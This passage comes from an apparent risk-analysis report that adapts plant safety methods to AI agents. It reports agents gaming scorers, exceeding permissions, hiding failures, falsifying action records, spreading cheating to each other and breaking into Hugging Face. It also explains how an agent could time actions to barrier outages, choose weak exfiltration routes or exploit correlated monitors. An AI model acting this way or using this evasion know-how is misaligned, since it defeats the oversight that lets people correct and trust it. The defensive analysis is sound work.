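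Repairs also distort the count. Once a company fixes the causes of its most frequent incidents, any later incident is more likely to be of a new kind, although there may be fewer incidents overall. The estimate requires a constant source of incidents, and a new model or set of tools breaks that requirement completely. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind of incident could be a misplaced file or the loss of a database.

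A company can test its list more directly by freezing it and counting how many later incidents fall outside it. The nuclear industry does well on a similar measure. Hunter reported no new component failure modes among the 74 accident precursors of 2015 to 2024. If the precursors are independent, that is consistent with a true rate of at most about 4% per precursor. If 5 of an AI company's next 20 incidents fell outside its frozen list, the company would know that its risk model was leaving out about a quarter of what goes wrong.

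## When the agent changes after the model is fitted

A risk model describes how a system behaved while the data were collected, and it can go out of date in three ways. The probabilities may drift while the causal links stay the same, as when a valve wears. The links themselves may change, so that one event starts to influence another. Or the agent may respond to being monitored, so that using the model changes the behaviour it describes. Plant engineers have good methods for the first problem and some for the second, but the third does not arise with parts such as valves, which do not respond to monitoring.

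### How plants keep up with change

For wear, engineers make the failure rate depend on age. A common formula is the Weibull rate,

h(t) = (k/θ) × (t/θ)^(k−1)

where t is the age of the part, θ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the rate is constant. With k = 2 it rises in proportion to age, so a five-year-old valve is five times as likely to fail in the next week as a one-year-old valve. Replacing the valve sets t back to zero. The formula is useful because many similar valves have already worn out, so engineers know the curve in advance.

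When nobody knows the curve, an analyst can let old data fade. In the gamma-Poisson method from the sugar refinery, this means multiplying both parameters by a number δ below 1 before adding each year's r failures and t years of observation:

α ← δα + r and β ← δβ + t

The prior for the explosion vents was so strong that seven failures in four years would have raised the estimate to only 0.31 failures a year. With forgetting (δ = 0.8) and the failures spread evenly, the estimate would reach 0.40. That is still far below the 1.75 failures a year in the recent data, so forgetting corrects an overconfident prior only slowly.

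Plants also switch between modes, such as start-up and steady running. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) can include the mode as a variable and keep a separate set of probability tables for each mode. If the log does not record the mode, the program can infer it from the readings, much as it inferred the state of the overheating tank. This suits a plant that returns to the same few modes, because there is past data on each one, but there is usually none on a new version of an agent.

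Changes to the plant itself go through a management-of-change review. American process-safety rules require companies to assess a change before making it, except for a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump built to the same specification. The reviewers decide which parts of the hazard analysis to redo. Such a review should catch changes like the new catalyst at Moerdijk.

A company that rents its AI model may get no chance to hold such a review, because the provider can update the model on its own schedule. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes this point about banks, which traditionally validate a model once and then record it in an inventory. An agent may be running on different weights the day after a bank validates it.

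### How far an average lags

Suppose an agent's failure rate doubles every four months. An analyst who estimates the current rate by averaging over the last W months will get too low a figure. With a doubling time of D months, the average as a share of the current rate is

D / (W × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−W/D))

For D = 4 and W = 12, this is 4 / (12 × 0.693) × (1 − 1/8) = 0.42, so the twelve-month average is 42% of the current rate.

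A shorter window lags less but contains fewer failures, so chance affects its estimate more. The table assumes that the agent now fails four times a month. The shortfall and the random error are percentages of the current rate, and the last column combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Window | Failures expected | Average as a share of the current rate | Random error | Combined error |
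|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 42% | 9% | 59% |
| 6 months | 15 | 62% | 16% | 41% |
| 3 months | 9 | 78% | 25% | 34% |
| 1 month | 4 | 92% | 48% | 49% |

Three months is the best of these windows, and its error is still about a third. With ten times as many failures, one month would be better than three, and the error would fall to about 17%. With a tenth as many, no window would get the error below about 60%. A risk model can therefore give a fairly current estimate for common failures, but not for the rare and serious ones it exists to predict.

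An analyst who knew the doubling time could correct for the lag by dividing the twelve-month average by 0.42. But agents often change in jumps, when a new version comes out. One month after a release that triples the failure rate, the average has risen by only 17%.

### Failure rates do not carry over between models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

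| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even related models differ greatly. If a company's work resembled the test, and it fitted its risk model to Claude Opus 5 and then upgraded to Opus 5.5, it would overestimate cheating by a factor of about 3.4. The uncertainty is considerable, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

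No single correction factor would fix the old estimates, because models that resist one kind of failure can be prone to another. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and the rates differed sharply between styles of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Neither benchmark can provide the failure rate for a particular office.

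Some changes between versions are larger still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. An estimate from the older model would be useless for the newer one. The drop to zero may also overstate the newer model's overall improvement, since OpenAI built the test after an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a model can improve on a known kind of failure without improving as much on others.

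### The total can stay level while the failures change

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026) repeats a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not say which model it was compared with.

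A shift like this can raise the risk even if the total number of failures stays the same. Suppose improper actions fall from 4% of runs to 2%, while unreported obstacles rise from 2% to 4%. Reviewers catch 90% of the improper actions but only 20% of the unreported obstacles, because nothing in the agent's report prompts them to look. Failures that get past review rise from 2.0% of runs (0.4% + 1.6%) to 3.4% (0.2% + 3.2%). A risk model therefore needs separate rates for kinds of failure that meet different barriers.

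The model's name doesn't reliably identify which variant an estimate applies to either. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Between 26 October, when SecureBio gained access, and 6 November, when it received the updated configurations, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one barrier fell from close to 1 to close to 0. The full production system refused throughout. An AI agent may therefore have no "replacement in kind", since two variants of the same model can behave in opposite ways.

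### Training can strengthen an arrow

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change that an ordinary failure rate would not show. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that an automated grader scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

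To separate them, the team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. It trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The team ran each condition about 300 times.

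| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the documents say the grader rewards task completion | When they say it rewards honesty | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 48% |

The average rate of promise-breaking rises by half, but the gap between the conditions grows from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a Bayesian network, the arrow from "what the grader rewards" to "breaks a promise" is weak for the early version and very strong for the late one. An analyst who had observed only the honesty condition would have recorded an improvement, with promise-breaking falling from 24% to 9%.

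Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of training and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so a greater readiness to follow any document does not fully explain the shift. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

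The percentages depend partly on the method. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The versions also came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They still show that training can change which conditions an agent's behaviour depends on.

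### New arrows between agents

Arrows can also appear when a company connects agents that used to work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

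In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. The model therefore needs an arrow between neighbours, under the same rule used for drawing arrows between barriers. Without that arrow, a model fitted to agents working alone, each with a 2% chance of cheating, would give a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 that two neighbours both cheat. If one agent's cheating raises its neighbour's chance to 44%, the probability is 0.02 × 0.44 = 0.0088, which is 22 times as high. Collecting more data on isolated agents would not correct the error.

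Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. In another test, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat. This second figure is harder to interpret because about a third of agents in some other conditions cheated without having seen a cheat.

### When behaviour depends on the monitoring rule

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments cannot safely predict the effect of a new policy from patterns in past data. Those patterns reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and people change their plans when the policy changes. This is the Lucas critique. For an AI agent, the logs provide

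P(violation | signal, old monitoring rule)

but a company choosing a new rule needs the same probability under the new one.

Suppose an agent leaks data in 100 of 10,000 runs, 80 times through an external mail service and 20 times by other routes. A model fitted to these logs predicts that blocking the mail service will leave 20 leaks. But if the agent finds another way to finish the job in half of the 80 blocked runs, and that way also leaks data, there will be 60 leaks. A monitor that covers only the mail service will record none of them.

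Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns a measure that people start to use as a target. Once they push on the measure, it tends to stop tracking what it used to track. An AI developer can cause this without any intention to mislead, simply by using a monitor to select training data:

1. In 1,000 runs, 100 contain a violation. The monitor catches 95 of them, so its PFD is 0.05.
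2. The developer discards the 95 flagged runs and trains the agent on the remaining 905, five of which contain violations that the monitor missed.
3. If the agent reproduces what it was trained on, violations fall from 10% of runs to about 0.55%, all of a kind that the monitor cannot detect.

An analyst who multiplies the new violation rate by the old PFD (0.0055 × 0.05) will estimate that about 0.028% of runs have an undetected violation. The true figure is 0.55%, which is 20 times as high and slightly above the 0.5% before training. The training was still useful because it removed the violations that the monitor could detect. But the monitor now adds no protection, and its clean record could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

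Learning from past behaviour still works in several situations. If the monitoring rule stays the same and the developer does not retrain the agent, the logs already include the agent's response to that rule. A monitor that only records, without blocking anything or influencing training, gives the agent little to adapt to. Limits built into the tools hold under any monitoring rule, so an agent without a network connection cannot email a file.

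Lucas proposed modelling the things that stay fixed when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Nobody has a reliable list of what stays fixed in an AI agent, but a company can measure the agent's response to a policy change directly. It could vary the alarm threshold at random between runs and compare how the agent behaves at each setting. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is more thorough because it changes what the model has learned about the grader and measures the effect. Neither method predicts how the agent will respond after further training, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

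### Refitting at each release

The most direct fix is to re-estimate the rates whenever the agent changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, 75 days later. A company that wanted 3,000 runs without a violation, enough to show that the violation rate is below 0.1%, would have to check 40 runs a day to finish by the time the next version arrived. A better approach is to replay recorded tasks on the new version before switching to it. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of this kind, which simulates deployment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

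Data from the previous version can help if the analyst discounts them. Suppose the previous version had 10 violations in 10,000 runs, and the new one has had 3 in 500. Pooling all the runs gives a rate of 13/10,500, or 0.12%. Using only the new runs gives 3/500, or 0.6%. Counting each old run as a twentieth of a new one gives 3.5/1,000, or 0.35%. The discount largely determines the estimate, so the analyst should base it on how much the rates changed at earlier releases.

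Refits also have to cover changes other than a new model. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that records the model version, the tools and a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions, and checks with the provider for updates. Their scheme blocks any agent without a current validation, and if an agent fails validation, it also blocks every agent that depends on its output. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten working. The simulation shows only that the rule works as designed, but the principle is sound because a change in one agent can invalidate estimates for the agents downstream.

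### Detecting a change

Refitting at releases misses an agent that drifts between them, as the coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* did while it accumulated memories.

A standard method for detecting slow drift is the cumulative sum, which can raise an alarm even when no single month would do so on its own. Each month, the analyst adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts a reference level, resetting the total to zero if it turns negative. Suppose the normal rate is four failures a month, the reference level is six and the alarm limit is five. Months with 5, 7, 9 and 8 failures give totals of 0, 1, 4 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month.

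Changes in the rate of a rare failure take many runs to detect. If 1% of runs contain a violation, 1,000 runs should contain about 10. An alarm that sounds at 16 or more would go off about 5% of the time if the rate hasn't changed, and about 84% of the time if it has doubled. If it has doubled, about 20 violations would have occurred by the end of the 1,000 runs. For a rate that starts at 0.1%, the same test takes 10,000 runs.

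Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the agent's written reasoning so they don't have to wait for failures. Their program converts the reasoning into lists of numbers and compares them with samples recorded at validation, at least 500 of them for the riskiest agents. In the simulation, it flagged every agent that had drifted and no others. A common shortcut for setting the alarm threshold would have flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents when nothing had changed. Because the drift was simulated, the result is only weak evidence of how well the method detects drift in practice. Reasoning can also change without any change in risk, so an alarm is a reason to test the agent again, but it cannot provide the new failure rate.

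### Expiry dates

An estimate can also carry an expiry date, which protects against changes that nobody detects. To calculate one, suppose that in 95% of months an agent's failure rate changes by no more than a factor of two in either direction, and that the monthly changes are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. After t months, the 95% range is a factor of 2^√t either way. If the rate is exactly 1% today, the range in four months is 0.25% to 4%. If the company can tolerate at most 3%, the estimate expires when 2^√t reaches 3, after about two and a half months.

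The factor of two is the weak point because it has to come from the company's own history of changes, and a new release may cause a larger jump than any before it. An estimate should therefore expire on the calculated date or at the next change to the model, its tools, its safeguards or its monitor, whichever comes first. Changes to the monitor count because the logs record behaviour under the old rule. Until new data arrive, the company needs a default that does not depend on the expired number, such as human approval for every irreversible action. If estimates expired very quickly, that default would become burdensome, and staff under pressure might start renewing old estimates without testing anything.

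## When barriers fail together or the agent chooses the moment

A risk model can have an up-to-date probability of failure on demand (PFD) for every barrier and still be badly wrong. Multiplying PFDs, as Sibilski did for tank 610, is correct only if the barriers fail independently and the timing of demands is unrelated to the barriers' condition.

### Which layers count

Chemical engineers call Sibilski's method layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Each analysis covers one cause and one consequence. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, reviews how companies use LOPA and estimates that engineers have probably done several million of these analyses.

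A barrier earns credit only if it is independent of the initiating event and of every other barrier that earns credit. In practice this leads to some strict rules:

- A work crew counts once per scenario. If the night shift is supposed to respond to an alarm and later to close a valve by hand, the analyst may credit only one of the two.
- A barrier includes everything it needs in order to work. Studies at several companies put the PFD of a relief valve at 0.001 to 0.02, but the chance that someone had left a shut-off valve next to it closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag on the valve marking it as sealed open.
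- Equipment with a shared part is one barrier. Some companies have taken a protection system with two sensors, two valves and one controller and counted it as two systems.

The last of these mistakes can make the estimated risk much too low. Suppose two sensor and valve pairs share one controller. Each pair has a PFD of 0.02, and the controller has a PFD of 0.005. If we treat them as two separate systems, each with its own controller, the probability that both fail is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006. With the shared controller, it is 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0054, about nine times as high.

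The calculation for tank 610 would probably break the rule against crediting the same crew twice, because both the design margin and the response to the alarm depended on the operators. Crediting them once raises the calculated frequency from one release in a million years to one in 100,000 years.

Bridges and colleagues write that the independence rule is "not often violated, at least not intentionally", though it happens occasionally. They give no count, so the claim is an impression from consultants who have seen many plants. They are much more worried about PFDs that analysts copy from a handbook and nobody checks against the plant's test records.

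That second problem also undermines independence. The same managers decide how often technicians test the valves, how well operators train and how quickly broken parts get replaced. If those managers neglect this work, every PFD rises at once, as happened at Bhopal. Bridges and colleagues regard any LOPA result below 1 in 10,000 per year as meaningless, because shared human errors probably outweigh everything else at that level.

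They support this with a comparison from nuclear power, where they count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years. That is nearly 1,000 times the rate risk assessments had predicted, which was about one in a million per reactor-year. The comparison is crude because it pools very different reactors and includes three accidents that they say never became public. Without those three, the rate is still more than 500 times the prediction.

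### The beta factor

Engineers can put a number on shared failures. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, splits each barrier's failures into those that it suffers alone and those that hit all the barriers in a group at the same time. If Q is the PFD of each barrier and β is the shared fraction, two barriers both fail with probability

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two barriers each fail with probability Q = 0.01 and share no failures, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are shared, it is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, about eleven times as high.

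Adding more barriers of the same kind then reduces the risk very little. If all three barriers were independent, the third would reduce the probability that every barrier fails from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With β at 0.1, that probability falls only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because the shared failures also disable the third barrier. The June 2026 bow-tie, which counts the same alignment techniques on three paths, has no term for shared failures.

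β is hard to estimate, especially for software. Pumps wear out at different rates, but two copies of a program contain the same defects and respond to the same input in the same way. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the central problem of digital safety systems at nuclear plants, and mentions a commonly used estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that safety software fails on demand. If four redundant channels failed independently at that rate, all four would fail together once in 10 quadrillion demands. If they run identical software and a defect causes the failure, the chance that all four fail is still 1 in 10,000.

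Buying the software from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. In 1990, four mathematics programs written by different companies in different programming languages all produced the same wrong results.

Shorthill and colleagues estimate the shared fraction by grading a system's defences in seven areas, such as testing, safety culture and how similar the inputs are. The fraction ranges from 0.00076 with the best grade in every area to 0.76 with the worst. Similarity of inputs has the largest weight, so a system with the worst grade for inputs and the best grade in the other six areas still has a shared fraction of 0.24.

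The grades are a rough guide. Each step from one grade to the next divides the score by about 5.6 in every area, which looks more like a scoring convention than a measurement. But the emphasis on inputs makes sense, and by that standard two AI monitors that read the same activity log would presumably score poorly.

### When one model checks another

Companies often use one language model to check another's work, or have a panel of models vote on it. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less these checks help.

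*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

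Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones were more similar to each other. Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

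Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

For two judges with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors,

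P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the probability that both judges are wrong is 0.048. The first judge is wrong 8% of the time, and the second is also wrong in 0.048/0.08, or 60%, of those cases. A risk model that gives the second judge a PFD of 0.08 therefore greatly understates the risk, because its PFD is about 0.6 when the first judge has failed. When errors are rare, ρ has nearly the same role as β.

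A similar formula gives the number of independent judges that would average out errors as well as a panel of n:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten smaller open-weight judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges are worth 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss in a panel of nine. Changing the type of judge may not be enough to make errors independent either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

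Errors in the answer keys may account for some of the correlation. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and each judge also makes independent mistakes on 5% of the questions. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.33 even though their real mistakes are independent. Wrong keys affect accurate models most, since those models make few other errors, so they could also explain part of the trend towards more shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors made little difference, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect of a few wrong labels.

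Judging responses also differs from watching an agent for dangerous actions. To get the right number for its own monitors, a company has to plant violations and record how many of those that get past one monitor also get past the other.

A weaker model can be a good second check. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges averaged only 0.07. At that correlation, an open-weight judge that is wrong 34% of the time would miss about 45% of a frontier judge's errors, while another frontier judge would miss 60%. But the open-weight judge would also object to about a third of the frontier judge's correct decisions. Checks that don't use a language model, such as withholding a permission from the agent, avoid this trade-off.

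LOPA's rule about work crews applies well to AI agents. If the same model reviews an agent's plan, watches its actions and reads its final report, a cautious analyst would credit the model only once. Bridges and colleagues say LOPA cannot be used at all for barriers that are not independent, and that the analyst needs a fault tree or event tree instead. A Bayesian network with arrows between the dependent barriers would also work.

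### Waiting for a gap

Demands and failures can coincide even when nobody plans it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to stop it freezing. The power fails about once a year, and the temperature is below freezing for about seven days a year. If the two were independent, the pipe would freeze about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some power failures. If it causes a fifth of them, the pipe freezes about once in five years.

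An agent could produce a much stronger link between the two by acting only when a barrier is down. Suppose a barrier develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 per year, and technicians test it once a year and repair what they find. A fault lasts half a year on average before the test reveals it, so the average PFD is

0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

If demands on the barrier come at random, 0.1 times a year, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year. Suppose instead that an agent can see whether the barrier is working and acts only when it isn't. Every fault then leads to an accident, so the accident rate is about 0.02 per year, 20 times as high with the same equipment.

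The 0.02 is also the upper limit on accidents under constant demand, if staff repair the barrier after each one. Bridges and colleagues make this point about ordinary equipment that has to act many times between tests. But a barrier under constant demand blocks many attempts, and these warn the operators. An agent that waits makes no attempts until one will succeed, so its record looks perfect until then.

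The calculation assumes that the agent always wants to act and can see the barrier's condition perfectly, so it gives an upper limit. But a fairly poor clue is enough to do most of the damage. Suppose some sign, such as a slow response from the monitoring server, appears 90% of the time when the barrier is down and 1% of the time when it is working. If the agent acts when it notices the sign,

P(barrier down | agent acts) = 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.48

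The barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1% at a random moment and 48% at the moments the agent chooses. Routine tests give the 1% figure, but the risk model should use the 48% figure.

A second barrier still helps a great deal if it is independent. The table gives accidents per year for barriers that all have a fault rate of 0.02 and the same test day.

| Barriers | Random demands, 0.1 a year | Agent that waits until every barrier is down |
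|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Two, independent | 0.000013 | 0.0004 |
| Two, with a tenth of faults shared | 0.00011 | 0.0023 |

An independent second barrier cuts the waiting agent's accident rate by a factor of 50. If the two barriers share a tenth of their faults, the reduction falls to a factor of about nine, and shared faults cause nearly all the remaining accidents.

More frequent testing, the usual remedy at a plant, does not help much against an agent that chooses when to act. Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces accidents from random demands by a factor of 12, because each fault lasts a twelfth as long. An agent that needs two weeks to notice and exploit a fault would miss nearly half of its chances, but one that can act within minutes could still exploit almost every fault.

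A more effective design stops the agent when the barrier fails. If the agent's actions need the monitor's signature, the agent cannot act while the monitor is offline. If this design covers 90% of the ways the monitor can fail, the waiting agent's accident rate drops from 0.02 to 0.002 per year. The company could also hide the monitor's status from the agent, although an agent can sometimes infer it from delays and error messages.

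An agent can choose the route as well as the moment. Suppose a network has ten routes for getting data out, nine guarded by barriers with a PFD of 0.001 and one by a barrier with a PFD of 0.1. An agent that picks a route at random gets through about 1% of the time, while one that knows the weak route gets through 10% of the time. Averages over many routes or days are therefore the wrong input for an agent that searches, and testing for the weakest point gives a better one.

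### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited outside investigators, who published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

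Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, which affects what anyone can infer from the rest. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

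Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search transcripts that included its own work, so the search and the work may share some blind spots. The search missed several falsified records that they knew about, and they expect the true number to be somewhat higher.

The isolation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on one internal service, which the agents used to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Among other errors, a conventional risk model would probably have listed the isolation and the block as two separate barriers, even though the service was a common cause of failure for both, like the shared controller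 in a plant.

The model would also have treated each agent's attempts as separate. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. On average, 0.1 of them get through. If they can share what they find, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds. All 1,000 can then get through, so the average rises to 95.

Demands on the barriers also did not come at random. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way out. The frequency of the initiating event therefore depended on the tasks OpenAI assigned, and giving agents an acceptable way to report an impossible task would have reduced that frequency.

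The incident is better evidence of agents searching for weak points than of agents waiting for the right moment. They kept trying until they found weak points, including software flaws that nobody had known about. The assumption that failure modes are known in advance therefore failed too.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation between agents | Failed through the shared service |
| Block on internet access | Stopped one agent at first, then failed through the same service |
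| Production safeguards and monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Absent from these tests |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Sounded on 27 June, but staff let the run continue; an alert on 19 July led to a shutdown |
| Agents' own refusals | Some agents declined to take part, but the others carried on |
| Permission checks at Hugging Face | Denied one agent wider access; other agents got further |
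| Hugging Face's intrusion detection | Flagged the attack, and the company contained it |

The agents' refusals were not independent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it had no authority to touch Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a "GO" message. Vaid found a similar influence between agents in experiments on cheating.

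OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders to the June alert traced the suspicious activity to the test and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under LOPA's rules, the barrier includes the person who has to act on the alarm, so this one failed even though the alarm worked. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

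The same report calls for several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. The controls that contained the intrusion at Hugging Face came closest to that, because they belonged to another company with its own staff and security data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-assisted system flagged the intrusion and the company then closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents lost their access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests.

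## When the agent can shape the evidence

Bayes' rule requires the probability of each reading in each possible state. Engineers can measure those probabilities for a thermometer because its errors don't depend on how people will use the reading. A deceptive agent may choose what to report based on how people will respond. Its log may be accurate on a thousand routine matters and false on the one that would make somebody stop it, so its accuracy on routine matters is poor evidence that it reports accurately when the truth would get it stopped.

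### An alarm that stays silent

The overheating tank shows how this affects a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN). The tank starts normal. Its alarm sounds with probability 0.01 when the tank is normal, 0.30 when it is degraded and 0.90 in a runaway reaction. Suppose the alarm is silent for two minutes. After the first minute, the estimate is 98.6% normal and 1.4% degraded. The prediction for the second minute, before the alarm's silence is taken into account, is 96.7% normal, 3.2% degraded and 0.07% runaway. Multiplying these by the probabilities of silence (0.99, 0.70 and 0.10) and rescaling them to total 100% puts the chance of a runaway at about 0.007%.

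Now suppose that the alarm sounds with probability 0.01 in every state. Silence is then equally likely in all three, so it carries no information and only the prediction remains:

P(runaway after two minutes) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

That is 0.1%, about 14 times as high. The operator's screen still shows 0.007% because the program uses the old sensor table. The gap widens as the silence continues.

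| Silent minutes | Alarm works as the table assumes | Alarm sounds at 0.01 in every state | Alarm works except in a runaway, when it sounds at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

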